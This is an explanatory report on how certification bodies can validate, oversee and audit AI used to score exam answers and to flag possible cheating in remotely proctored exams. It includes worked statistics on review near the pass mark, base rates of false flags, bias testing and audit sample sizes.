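The Board can't rely on somebody else's validation. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so the Board has reason to test again even when it only changes the instructions to the same model. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that the best language models can approximate human scores on complex writing, particularly when they follow the scoring guide closely.

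The evidence on short answers, which are closer to the Board's case answers, is less encouraging. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled 890 kappas from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions, and its full title refers to AI's "short-answer shortcomings". Most evaluations report only kappa or a correlation, as *LLM Judges as Raters* points out. All of this research is on pupils and students, and results may differ for working professionals.

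### Three ways to combine AI and examiners

The most cautious design uses the AI as a second rater. An examiner and the AI both score every answer, as with Massachusetts's grade 10 essays, and another examiner resolves any large difference between the scores. This catches errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share, such as rewarding a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose. It saves the certification body money only if the AI replaces a second examiner.

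Alternatively, the AI scores alone and examiners check some of its work. The American accountancy examination used this design for its writing tasks. PTE Academic, an English-language test, has fully automated scoring. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* cites research by Leaton Gray and Popov (2025) in which PTE candidates valued the consistency but questioned whether the system captured nuances. It also cites speech-scoring systems that were consistent but too lenient. Consistency can make such errors harder to notice, because rescoring an answer gives the same wrong result.

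The Texas school tests also use low-confidence referral, in which the AI scores most answers and sends those with the lowest confidence scores to people. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. The Board could check this by sorting its 500 validation results by confidence. Referral would be worthwhile if the least confident tenth contained half of the serious errors, but no better than picking answers at random if it contained only a tenth of them.

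### Where review changes the result

The Council is considering letting its AI score alone, with human checks. In a trial year, examiners mark the written task of all 20,000 candidates without seeing the AI's marks. The AI and the examiners agree on pass or fail for 97 per cent of candidates and disagree on the other 600.

The 97 per cent sounds better than it is. The written task carries only 10 of the 100 marks, so a candidate with 75 marks from the rest of the examination passes whatever the AI does, and one with 50 fails. A model that gave everyone a 6 would also agree with the examiners about most candidates. The Council learns more from where the disagreements are:

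| AI total (passing score 70) | Candidates | Disagreements | Share | Examiner time per disagreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 or 70 | 800 | 280 | 35% | 17 minutes |
| 68 or 71 | 800 | 170 | 21% | 28 minutes |
| 67 or 72 | 800 | 90 | 11% | 53 minutes |
| All others | 17,600 | 60 | 0.3% | 29 hours |

The 2,400 candidates nearest the passing score are 12 per cent of the total but account for 540 of the 600 disagreements, or 90 per cent. Most of the AI's errors are small, and a small error changes the result only for someone close to the passing score of 70. For example, marking one point too harshly would wrongly fail a candidate given 69 but not one given 62.

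Some of the 540 disagreements may not be the AI's mistakes, because two examiners would also disagree about many of these candidates. To find out how often examiners disagree, the Council could have a second examiner mark 300 of the 2,400 answers. If the two examiners disagreed on the result for 54 of them, or 18 per cent, the AI's disagreement rate of 22.5 per cent would be only slightly worse, and a clearer scoring guide might help more than a better model.

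These figures can also be used to test NCCA's view that a programme need not review every score individually. For simplicity, this example treats the examiners' result as correct and assumes that in later years a reviewer detects 70 per cent of the AI's wrong results and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the right ones. Reviewing the 2,400 would correct 378 results and make 37 right ones wrong. That leaves 259 wrong results (162 missed, 37 wrongly reversed and 60 never reviewed), so the share of correct results would rise from 97 to 98.7 per cent. Reading the other 17,600 answers would correct about 42 more and take 1,760 hours. The Council would gain far more by using some of that time to review the 2,400 again, because they contain 199 of the 259 remaining wrong results.

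NCCA's position therefore seems right for an examination like this one, unless an ordinary fail counts as an adverse decision that a person must review. The position depends on errors clustering near the passing score, and the Council knows that they do only because its examiners marked everything for a year. A body with 200 candidates a year should keep reading every answer, which would take 20 hours a year.

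The 60 distant errors still affect candidates, but a random sample of 300 would contain only about one of these errors. Because they have to be large, the Council can look for their likely causes: an empty or truncated file, an answer in the wrong box, or a written score far out of line with the candidate's other results. NCCA's Standard 19 also requires this kind of search, since the reviews it expects include detecting bias and resolving anomalies.

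After the trial year, the Council must detect changes in the model. Its random sample of 300 answers a year lets it compare the AI's marks with an examiner's on 25 answers a month. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, their monthly average has a standard error of 1.5/√25 = 0.3. The Council could investigate whenever the average moves more than 0.6 marks from its usual value, which would cause a false alarm about one month in twenty. This check would detect a one-mark shift in about nine months out of ten, but a half-mark shift in fewer than four out of ten. Half a mark can decide the result for someone on 69 or 70, so the Council should also track the average over several months and compare a larger sample whenever the supplier announces a new version.

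## Overseeing AI that watches candidates

An examiner who doubts an AI's score can mark the same answer again. A proctoring flag is harder to check, because the behaviour that caused it is over and the reviewer has only a recording and computer logs. If few candidates cheat, most flags will be false even when the software works fairly well. A reviewer who does not know this is likely to accuse honest people.

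### From the webcam to a flag

A person can proctor an exam remotely without AI. BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes the steps in its *Remote Proctor Guidelines for Candidates* (2026). The proctor asks for identity documents over a video link, uses the webcam to check that the candidate is alone at a clear desk, unlocks the exam, and then watches and listens while the candidate works. AI can help with or take over each of these tasks.

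To check identity, the software converts the face on the document and the face on the webcam into two lists of numbers and measures how far apart they are. If the distance is below a set limit, it reports a match. A stricter limit stops more impostors but rejects more genuine candidates, such as someone whose passport photograph is nine years old.

During the exam, one program estimates where the candidate's head and eyes are pointing and logs an event if she looks away for more than a few seconds. Others check the video for a phone or a second face, and the audio for speech. Screen monitoring records what happens on the computer. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) treated three actions as suspicious: selecting text in a question, right-clicking and leaving the exam page. Some products also analyse typing, as does the high-risk system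 in the European Commission's example.

The software then combines these events, often into a single score, and flags the session if the score is high enough. None of the events is cheating in itself. What a person can do about the flag depends on when they see it:

| When a person sees the flag | Who sees it | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| During the exam | A live proctor | Speak to the candidate, ask to see the desk, pause the clock |
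| After the exam, before results | A reviewer at the proctoring company or the certification body | Hold back the result while they investigate |
| Whenever the client opens a report | The client's own staff | Nothing, if they never open it |

The last arrangement has a poor record. When the proctoring company ProctorU stopped selling AI-only monitoring in 2021, it said its clients had reviewed only about one in ten flagged sessions.

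### What NCCA and ISO allow

NCCA's Standard 18 requires human proctors and forbids AI from ending or invalidating an exam on its own. Qualified staff should oversee the software and handle false positives and technical faults. NCCA does not specify how many candidates one proctor may watch or whether the proctor must watch live. A certification body might argue that someone who views every recording afterwards is a proctor, but that person could not help a candidate whose camera fails during the exam.

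AI can also end an exam without anyone intending it. Suppose the software locks the screen whenever it can't detect the candidate's face. If nobody unlocks the screen before the time runs out, the software has in effect ended the exam, so a certification body should have a person respond to every lock within a minute or two.

ISO changed its position on AI supervision slightly while revising its standard. The February 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), permitted remote supervision by "an autonomous system" that met the standard's other requirements. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), refers instead to "invigilation by artificial intelligence" and no longer limits it to remote exams, so software could also supervise candidates at a test centre. The same edition still defines an invigilator as a person, so software that supervises an exam does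 not count as one.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft from November of that year, requires real-time invigilation unless the certification body can show how it meets the rest of the security clause. The body must also confirm each candidate's identity, keep unauthorised aids out of the exam, prevent candidates from reaching any during it, and check the results for signs of cheating. Software that records a session for later analysis cannot block access to such aids, so a body that relied on it would need another barrier, such as a locked browser. Anastasopoulos writes that bodies must provide continuous human oversight of AI and "clear justification" for invigilation that is not in real time.

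For a body with both accreditations, the difference mostly affects cost. If the Council's sittings last two hours and one proctor can watch 20 candidates, its 20,000 remote sittings need 2,000 hours of live proctoring a year. ISO might let the Council replace much of that with software, as long as people oversaw the software and reviewed its flags, but NCCA would not. The Council could seek NCCA accreditation for only some of its programmes and proctor the others differently, but it would then have to explain why only some of its candidates got a human proctor.

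Neither set of rules requires the software to catch any particular share of cheats. During the pandemic, British awarding organisations told Ofqual that a defined minimum acceptable standard for remote invigilation would be helpful.

### The security case

A human proctor watching through a webcam cannot see what is running on the candidate's computer. Akçapınar notes that browser extensions now let language models answer exam questions within seconds. A technician using such an extension would keep looking at the screen, stay silent and be alone in the room, so neither the proctor nor gaze tracking would notice the cheating. Software that monitors the computer might detect it, but if that fails, the Council could certify someone who cannot calibrate a ventilator.

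Supervision seems to affect scores. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a study by Dendir and Maxwell (2020) covering 648 students in two online courses. Average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier, unproctored classes. Less cheating probably explains part of the drop, but stress and differences between the classes may also contribute.

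Some organisations have decided that monitoring is no longer enough. ACCA, a global accountancy body, moved its scheduled exams to test centres in March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concerns about security "as technology evolves". Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, said in Accounting Today's *ACCA to end remote testing* that cheating systems were outpacing the available safeguards. In British school and college exams, JCQ's *Guidance for centres on remote invigilation* (2026) allows remote invigilation only in "very exceptional circumstances" and with the awarding body's prior approval.

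Test centres are probably better where candidates can reach one, provided that the centre also controls the computers. The exam that Akçapınar studied was held in person with proctors present, and the concern about extensions still applied. ACCA has centres in more than 90 countries, but a small certification body may have none. Even ACCA kept remote exams for students with no centre in their country, and kept one diploma remote everywhere. A body whose candidates cannot reach a centre has good reason to use AI monitoring, because the alternative is a human proctor who cannot see the most likely form of cheating.

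### Why most flags are false

Suppose candidates cheat in 1 per cent of the Council's 20,000 sittings, and the software flags 80 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest candidates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 990 | 18,810 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,150 | 18,850 | 20,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,150 flags (14 per cent) are correct. The software is much more likely to flag a cheat than an honest candidate, but there are 99 honest candidates for every cheat. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each takes about 192 hours.

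Overall accuracy hides this, as it does in the overseers' qualifying test. The supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, so the Council should ask for the detection rate and the false-flag rate separately.

With *c* for the share of candidates who cheat, *s* for the share of cheats flagged and *f* for the share of honest candidates flagged, the share of flags that are right is

*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

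The result depends heavily on *c*, which nobody knows:

| Sittings with cheating | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,150 | 14% |
| 5% | 1,750 | 46% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 64% |
| 30% | 5,500 | 87% |

The last row is less absurd than it may look. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a review by Newton and Essex (2024) in which 29.9 per cent of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 per cent during it. The reviewers caution that such surveys probably underreport cheating. However, the students who admitted to cheating did not necessarily cheat in every exam, and few of those surveyed had a professional certificate at stake. The Council can check its assumed rate of cheating against its own flags. For this software, a rate of 1 per cent would be plausible if 1,150 sittings were flagged, but wrong if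 5,500 were.

At 1 per cent, a reviewer should start by assuming that the flagged candidate is probably honest, since the odds of cheating are 160 to 990, or about 1 to 6. If the Council wants to be 95 per cent certain before it accuses anyone, which means odds of 19 to 1, the recording would have to show something about 118 times as common among flagged cheats as among flagged honest candidates. If flagged cheats looked at the floor twice as often as flagged honest candidates, seeing a candidate do so would raise the probability of cheating only from 14 to 24 per cent. Footage of a phone displaying the exam question would be enough evidence by itself.

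Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and most of the flags they review are against honest candidates. If a reviewer upholds 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, she will uphold 144 correct flags and about 50 false ones. About a quarter of the people she accuses will be innocent.

The Council could ask the supplier to raise the score needed for a flag. If this cut the false-flag rate to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent, the system would produce 318 flags, 38 per cent of them correct, and reviewing them would take 53 hours. But 80 cheats would go unflagged instead of 40. With a live proctor watching as well, that may be a reasonable trade-off, because each false flag can also interrupt an honest candidate mid-question.

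### What tests of detection have found

The 80 and 5 per cent figures are invented, and real products may do much worse. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans and colleagues tested one widely used system on 30 computing students. They asked six to cheat and five others to act nervous but work honestly. The software flagged none of the six cheaters, and a person who also checked caught only one. Six people are too few to establish a detection rate, computing students may be unusually good at evading software, and suppliers have had five years to improve. The result is still a reason to test a supplier's figures before accepting them.

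More recent research on screen monitoring has a different weakness, which is that its risk labels do not distinguish cheating from innocent behaviour. Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, labelled 23 of 52 programming students (44 per cent) as high-risk because of the copying, right-clicking and loss of page focus in their exam logs, although the class sat the exam in front of proctors. Some of these students may have cheated, but others may select text as they read. The study then tried to predict the labels from students' online activity in the first eight weeks of the course. The best model predicted the label correctly for 73 per cent of the students, compared with 56 per cent for a model that labelled everybody low-risk.

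Even a perfect model of this kind would predict who gets flagged rather than who cheats. A certification body should not show reviewers any such prediction, because it could anchor their judgement, just as an AI's mark can anchor an examiner's.

Some certification bodies may also run written answers through an AI-text detector. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which fourteen detectors were less than 80 per cent accurate overall and missed about half of the AI-generated passages after someone edited or paraphrased them. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026) compared four detectors on 160 documents and found real improvement, with few false positives. But those documents were papers, and a case answer in a certification exam may be only a few sentences long.

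The Council can test its proctoring system by having staff pose as candidates and cheat in agreed ways, using a phone, a helper off camera and a browser extension. If the system flagged 40 of 50 such attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 67 to 89 per cent. The Council should report results for each method separately, since a system could catch every phone but no extensions. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would reveal much less, because the Council should expect fewer than one cheat among 300 sessions, and a skilled cheat would look honest on the recording.

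### Who gets flagged more often

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) found that the software flagged students with darker skin for review more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often of all. The study is four years old and does not show how today's products behave, but it gives certification bodies reason to demand current flag rates by skin tone.

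Disability can have a similar effect even if the cameras work equally well for everyone. Gaze and movement monitoring flags atypical behaviour, which a candidate with a tic, a squint or attention deficit disorder may show throughout the exam. Text detectors can also misjudge people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of non-native writers' English-test essays as AI-generated, but classified American eighth graders' essays almost perfectly.

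A higher false-flag rate also makes each flag weaker evidence. Suppose the Council's software flags 15 per cent of honest candidates in one group instead of 5 per cent, and members of the group cheat no more than anyone else. Only about 5 per cent of that group's flags would be correct. A reviewer who upholds 5 per cent of false flags would wrongly accuse about seven of every 1,000 people in the group, against two or three of every 1,000 among other candidates. This would happen even if she treated every recording the same way, so careful review reduces the harm from biased software but does not remove the bias. The Council therefore has to compare flag rates between groups as part of its audits.

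### While the exam is still running

The live proctor should normally let a flagged exam continue, because the Council can still withhold the result if the candidate turns out to have cheated. An honest candidate whose exam is stopped may have to wait months and pay another fee to retake it, and she may perform worse the second time.

Often the proctor doesn't need to interrupt. With 20 candidates to a proctor and 5.75 per cent of sessions flagged, each proctor gets about one flagged session per sitting, so he has time to watch for a minute first. If he needs to act, he can pause the clock, ask the candidate to show her desk, and restore the lost time. He should describe what he needs ("please turn the camera to your left") and avoid suggesting that she has cheated, since she is probably honest and still has exam questions to answer.

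A human proctor may have to stop an exam when waiting would harm other people. If a candidate is photographing the questions, each further minute exposes more of them, and withholding her result later will not undo that. The proctor may also have to stop the exam when the person at the desk is plainly not the candidate. The proctor should record the reason at the time, and the software should not be able to stop an exam itself.

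### Reviewing the recording

The Board's software flags Petrie's session at minute 47 because it has detected a second voice. A reviewer could handle the flag as follows.

1. She reads the session notes. These list any technical faults, anything the live proctor saw, and any behaviour to expect because of an accommodation. They do not need to name the candidate's disability.
2. She watches the recording from two minutes before the flag to two minutes after it, with the sound on and the software's risk score hidden. She also watches two minutes from a quieter part of the exam, to see how Petrie normally behaves.
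3. She writes down what she sees and hears before interpreting it. "A man outside the room says 'it's on the landing'; candidate keeps typing" is an observation. "Candidate received help" is a conclusion.
4. She looks for an innocent cause and for evidence that would rule it out.
5. She checks whether the event could have helped. The logs show which question was on the screen and whether Petrie changed her answer. A remark about a parcel does not help anyone calibrate a pump.
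6. She dismisses the flag or refers it to a second reviewer, and records her reason either way.

The fourth step goes faster if reviewers have a list of common explanations, which they can extend as they dismiss flags:

| Flag | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away repeatedly | Tic, squint, habit while thinking | Whether she does it throughout, and whether answers follow |
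| Second voice | Neighbour, radio, reading aloud under an accommodation | What the voice says, and whether she responds |
| Face not visible | Poor light, camera fault, leaning forward | Whether the sound and typing continue normally |
| Second face | Child entering the room, poster on the wall | Whether the face moves, and how long it stays |
| Exam page loses focus | Pop-up message, software update, dropped connection | Computer and network logs for the same second |
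| Identity mismatch | Old photograph, new glasses, facial surgery | A second document, compared by a person |

The second reviewer should watch the same material without knowing what the first one concluded. In the Council's example, the first reviewer upheld 144 correct flags and about 50 false ones. If the second reviewer made mistakes independently and at the same rates, about 130 correct flags and two or three false ones would remain, and the extra review would take roughly 32 hours. The actual improvement would be smaller, because a misleading recording tends to mislead both reviewers. The second review would also let another 14 cheats go, which seems acceptable given that it would spare most of the 50 honest candidates an accusation.

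Even when both reviewers uphold a flag, they only open a misconduct case. The candidate has not yet had a chance to explain herself, and cancelling her score is a separate decision.

Reviewers who know that six flags in seven are false may start to dismiss them all out of habit. The Council can guard against this by planting recordings of staff cheating on purpose, as it plants wrong scores for its examiners. It can also include some recordings that the software never flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume every session contains something suspicious.

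Some recordings will remain unclear after two people have watched them. The Board should dismiss the flags on those recordings and keep them off any record that a later reviewer might see. A candidate with a tic will have it at every exam, and the software will probably flag her every time, so a reviewer could mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence against her.

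## Auditing AI-assisted decisions for error and bias

A reviewer who dismisses a proctoring flag against a candidate with a tic has treated that candidate fairly, but she can't tell from one recording whether the software flags everybody with a tic. An auditor can find out by comparing many decisions. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but a sample large enough to give a good estimate of the overall error rate may include too few people from a minority group to estimate the rate for that group.

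### Why audit the passes?

NCCA wants programmes to audit favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, because candidates do not appeal against passes they did not deserve. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes errors in both directions in IELTS, an English test that people take for visas, university entry and jobs. Between August 2023 and September 2025, software gave wrong marks in 93,865 of 7,786,614 tests. It had received some answer keys in the wrong order, and it sometimes rejected a correct word because the candidate had typed an accent. Cambridge English later raised 20,602 overall results and lowered 1,115.

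The 1,115 candidates whose scores were too high had no reason to complain, but complaints did not expose the far more common errors that lowered scores either. Ofqual reports that Cambridge English found the fault only while updating its error-monitoring system. Tuoi Tre News' *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test takers in Vietnam* describes a candidate who doubted his reading score of 7.0, later corrected to 8.5, but thought the scoring system could not be wrong.

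The IELTS software followed fixed answer keys and did not learn, so it is another example of software that needs checking even if it is not listed on the AI register.

### An audit from question to report

The Council wants to audit a year in which its AI scored the written task and examiners reviewed the answers nearest the passing score. It should first write down a question with a definite answer, such as "Did more than 1 per cent of candidates get the wrong result, and was the share higher among those writing in a second language?" "Is the AI fair?" is too vague. Setting the 1 per cent limit in advance stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the results.

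The population is every decision the question covers, here all 20,000 sittings, including those where an examiner changed the AI's mark. The auditor should check that the number of records matches the number of results issued. *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes* (Honawar, 2006) describes a recheck of the SAT, the American university entrance test, after 4,000 students had received wrong scores. The recheck left out 27,000 of 495,000 tests, and another 375 scores that were too low were later found among them. That error rate, 1.4 per cent, was higher than in the rest.

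The auditor then draws a random sample to estimate how common errors are, and a targeted sample of the answers most likely to contain them, such as those near the passing score or those whose marks an examiner overrode. The auditor must analyse the samples separately, because a targeted sample, like the Texas tests that Dallas chose to send for rescoring, can't show the overall error rate.

Two experts now re-mark each case from the original answer. They should not see the AI's mark, the final result, the candidate's group or which sample the case came from. Passes and fails should be mixed, because an expert who knows that every candidate failed may start looking for extra marks. Where there is a fixed answer key, someone also has to check the key, because an auditor who had re-marked IELTS tests with the misordered keys would have reproduced the errors.

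The auditor compares the experts' result with the AI's original mark to test the model, and with the final result to test the model together with its overseers. The auditor should count wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately for each group. If 300 second-language candidates had 10 wrongful fails and 2 wrongful passes, and 300 other candidates had 2 wrongful fails and 10 wrongful passes, both groups would have an error rate of 4 per cent, but the AI would favour the second group.

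*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines software that looks for mislabelled skin photographs. It reports no significant overall difference between dark and light skin in how often the software questioned labels for erythema, or reddened skin. But the software questioned labels marking erythema as present about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and labels marking it as absent only about half as often.

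Correcting an error means fixing the results and removing the cause. ISO's February 2025 draft requires a certification body to determine the cause of a failure, consider whether it could happen elsewhere, act promptly, record what it did and check whether the action worked. The Council would therefore have to search the other 19,400 sittings for any pattern it found in a sample of 600.

Results that are too high are harder to correct than results that are too low. Cambridge English first planned to raise every result that was too low but lower inflated results only where leaving them would do more harm than good. Ofqual replied that an awarding organisation should by default correct all affected results, and less than a month later Cambridge English agreed to do so. It offered everyone affected a refund or a free resit. A body that certifies hospital technicians has an even stronger reason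 to correct wrongful passes, because patients are at risk. But the technician has done nothing wrong and may have taken a job using her certificate, so an early free resit seems the fairest first step.

The audit report should give the question, the population, the sample sizes, the errors in each direction with their margins of uncertainty, and a named person and date for each correction. It should go to top management for the annual review.

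### How many cases to check

If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample by setting this probability to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If its experts found no errors in 300 cases, the Council could say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, assuming that the experts recognise errors when they see them.

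If a certification program audits a random sample of 300 AI-assisted decisions and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the overall error rate is below 1 per cent (3/300). A group that makes up 10 per cent of candidates would account for only about 30 of those decisions, so the upper limit for that group is about 10 per cent (3/30). The group's error rate could be several times the overall rate without the audit finding a single error.

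Stratified sampling mends this. The auditor divides the population into groups and draws a set number at random from each. At six minutes an answer for one expert, the Council has these options:

| Sample | Rate in the 10 per cent group, if no errors | Rate among the others, if no errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from everyone | Below 10% | Below 1.1% | 30 |
| 150 from each | Below 2% | Below 2% | 30 |
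| 300 from each | Below 1% | Below 1% | 60 |

The second option costs no more than the first, but gives a less precise rate for the majority. The Council must also weight the results to calculate an overall rate. If it finds 6 errors among 150 people in the small group (4 per cent) and 3 among 150 others (2 per cent), the overall rate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 per cent. Dividing 9 errors by 300 cases would give 3 per cent, which is too high because the small group makes up half the sample but only a tenth of all cases.

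Even 300 random cases would probably have caught some well-known failures:

| Failure | Share of tests or essays affected | Expected in a random 300 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed short answers, Texas, 2026 | 1.7% | 5.1 | 99% |
| IELTS, 2023–25 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 97% |
| SAT, October 2005 | 0.9% | 2.7 | 93% |
| AI-scored essays, Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.19% | 0.6 | 43% |

If a test has a fixed key, one answer that the software marks differently from the key is enough to start an investigation, because the two should always match. An odd essay mark is much weaker evidence of a fault, since examiners also disagree about essays. Cambridge English paid a fine of £875,000 and spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and prevention. Re-marking 300 IELTS tests by hand would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

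### Testing a difference between groups

The Council's proctoring software flagged 1,150 of 20,000 sittings. Suppose 180 of those flags came from one group's 2,000 sittings and the other 970 came from the remaining 18,000. The flag rate would be 9.0 per cent for that group and 5.4 per cent for everyone else.

The **difference in rates** is 3.6 percentage points, or 36 extra flags for every 1,000 sittings. The ratio of the rates is 9.0/5.39 = 1.67, so the software flags the smaller group two thirds more often. In employment law, the **impact ratio** normally compares rates of favourable outcomes. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Here the favourable outcome is to avoid a flag, and the ratio is 91.0/94.6 = 0.96, above that threshold. A supplier could correctly quote 0.96 and a critic 1.67, so an audit report should print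 the two underlying rates.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor compares it with the gap that random variation would normally produce. Across all sittings the flag rate is 1,150/20,000 = 0.0575. If both groups shared that rate, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.0575 × 0.9425 × (1/2,000 + 1/18,000)] ≈ 0.0055

and

*z* = (0.0900 − 0.0539) / 0.0055 ≈ 6.6

A *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty. A *z* of 6.6 would occur less than once in a billion times, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 1.9. An auditor who compares ten groups should expect some gaps to pass 1.96 by chance and could raise the threshold to about 2.8, which this result also exceeds.

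The test does not prove that the software is biased, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, members of the smaller group may be more likely to live with children or use older webcams. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) cites a New York Times interview with a student whose software flagged noise from the younger siblings she looked after. The test also does not show that anyone was wrongly accused, since reviewers may have dismissed every false flag.

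Comparing flag rates can't rule out that one group cheats more. If 1 per cent of candidates in each group cheat and the software catches 80 per cent of them, it must be wrongly flagging 8.3 per cent of honest candidates in the smaller group and 4.6 per cent in the larger. But the same flag rates would appear if the software wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest candidates in both groups and 5.8 per cent of the smaller group cheated.

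Blind review of the recordings can distinguish between these two explanations. About 16 of the smaller group's 180 flags (9 per cent) would be correct under the first explanation, compared with about 93 (52 per cent) under the second. Experts who watched all 180 recordings could easily tell these rates apart, provided that the cheating leaves some trace on the recording or in the logs.

### Questions that are harder for one group

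One group may have a lower pass rate because its members had less training, so the gap alone does not show that an examination is unfair. The narrower concept of **differential item functioning** (DIF) applies when candidates of equal ability, but from different groups, have unequal chances of answering a question correctly.

Suppose a language model drafts a question for the Board about a pump that is "playing up", and the reviewers miss the idiom. The psychometrician uses scores on the rest of the examination as the measure of ability:

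| Score on the other questions | Second-language candidates correct | Other candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 of 200 (40%) | 770 of 1,400 (55%) |
| Higher | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1,870 of 2,200 (85%) |
| All | 220 of 400 (55%) | 2,640 of 3,600 (73%) |

The overall gap is 18 points, but part of it arises because more of the second-language candidates have lower scores. If they had answered correctly as often as the others in each row, their overall rate would have been 70 per cent, against 73 per cent for the others. The 15-point gap within each row is the DIF.

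The **Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio** combines the rows into one figure. For each row, the psychometrician multiplies the other candidates' correct answers by the second-language candidates' wrong ones and divides by the number of people in the row. She adds up the results, then divides by the same sum with right and wrong exchanged:

(770 × 120/1,600 + 1,870 × 60/2,400) / (630 × 80/1,600 + 330 × 140/2,400) = 104.5/50.75 ≈ 2.06

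At the same level of ability, other candidates have about twice the odds of answering correctly. Psychometricians often treat an odds ratio above about 1.9 as large. In practice, they would use many more than two score bands.

Subject-matter experts still have to decide whether the differential item functioning (DIF) is unfair. Understanding the idiom "playing up" is not part of the job, so they should reword the question. If the question had asked candidates to interpret an English safety notice that every technician must follow, they might keep it. DIF analysis can also miss a problem that affects the whole exam. If every question contained difficult English, second-language candidates' total scores would fall too, so the psychometrician would match them with less able candidates and might find no DIF.

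Auditors should also compare a score gap between groups on a suspect question with the usual gap. Massachusetts DESE describes a Stanford-led study of a state school test with a disputed essay prompt. Black students did slightly worse than white students on the day of the prompt, but the difference was within the normal variation on past tests. The department still looked for individual students whom the prompt might have harmed more, and identified 61 whose earlier answers had put them on track for the score they needed to graduate.

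### When fairness measures conflict

A certification body can't always satisfy every measure of fairness at once. If 1 per cent of one group cheats and 5 per cent of another, and the Council's software has the same error rates for both, then on the earlier proctoring figures 14 per cent of flags in the first group and 46 per cent in the second would be correct. The Council could make flags equally reliable by cutting the false-flag rate in the first group from 5 to about 1 per cent, but then honest people in the second group would be about five times as likely to be flagged as honest people in the first.

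For proctoring, equal false-flag rates seem the better choice, since an honest candidate should not face a higher risk of being flagged because other members of her group cheat. For scoring, equally competent candidates should have equal chances of passing, even if pass rates then differ between groups. A body that forced the pass rates to match would have to certify some people it considered incompetent or fail some it considered competent. This assumes that the examination measures competence fairly, so a large gap in pass rates is still a good reason to check it.

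The Council should choose its measures before it sees the results. Otherwise it could always pick the one on which it does best.

### Missing data and small programmes

Many certification bodies don't know their candidates' ethnicity or first language. They can ask in a voluntary survey after the examination, explain the purpose, and keep the answers away from examiners and reviewers. They already hold some useful data, such as the examination language and any accommodations. ISO (2026), in the published standard, describes fairness as covering people with disabilities and "any other identified characteristic", so there are groups to examine beyond ethnicity and sex. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* cites the case of a student whom a proctoring system ejected for using a zoom function that was part of their accommodation.

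Guessing a candidate's group from a name or photograph tends to hide differences between groups. If only 60 per cent of the 2,000 people whom the Council assigned to the smaller group belonged to it, the measured flag rates would be about 7.6 and 5.5 per cent instead of 9.0 and 5.4. The ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.36 with no change in the software.

A small programme can re-mark every answer and still have too few candidates from a group to rule out bias against that group. If only 20 of its 200 candidates a year come from one group, a year with no errors among them shows only that the system's long-run error rate for that group is probably below 14 per cent. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling*, a study of skin-analysis software, found no significant disadvantage for people with dark skin. But that group had only 28 to 47 cases, and the study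 notes that failing to detect a disparity does not confirm that there is none.

Combining three years would give 60 candidates and a limit of about 5 per cent, as long as the model and its instructions had stayed the same. Several bodies that use the same product could also pool their results. A third option is to rewrite 100 old answers with typical second-language grammar but the same technical content, and see whether the AI's marks fall. This needs no demographic data, though the rewritten answers may not resemble real ones closely enough.

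### Who audits, and when

ISO's draft forbids auditors from auditing their own work and requires them to know the certification process, auditing and the standard itself. The psychometrician who validated the Council's scoring model should therefore not audit it, and neither should the examiners who reviewed its marks. A small certification body could exchange auditors with another. An outside consultant is more independent of the staff but may hope for another contract, so it is safer for the governing board to appoint her and receive her report than for the manager of the AI system to do so.

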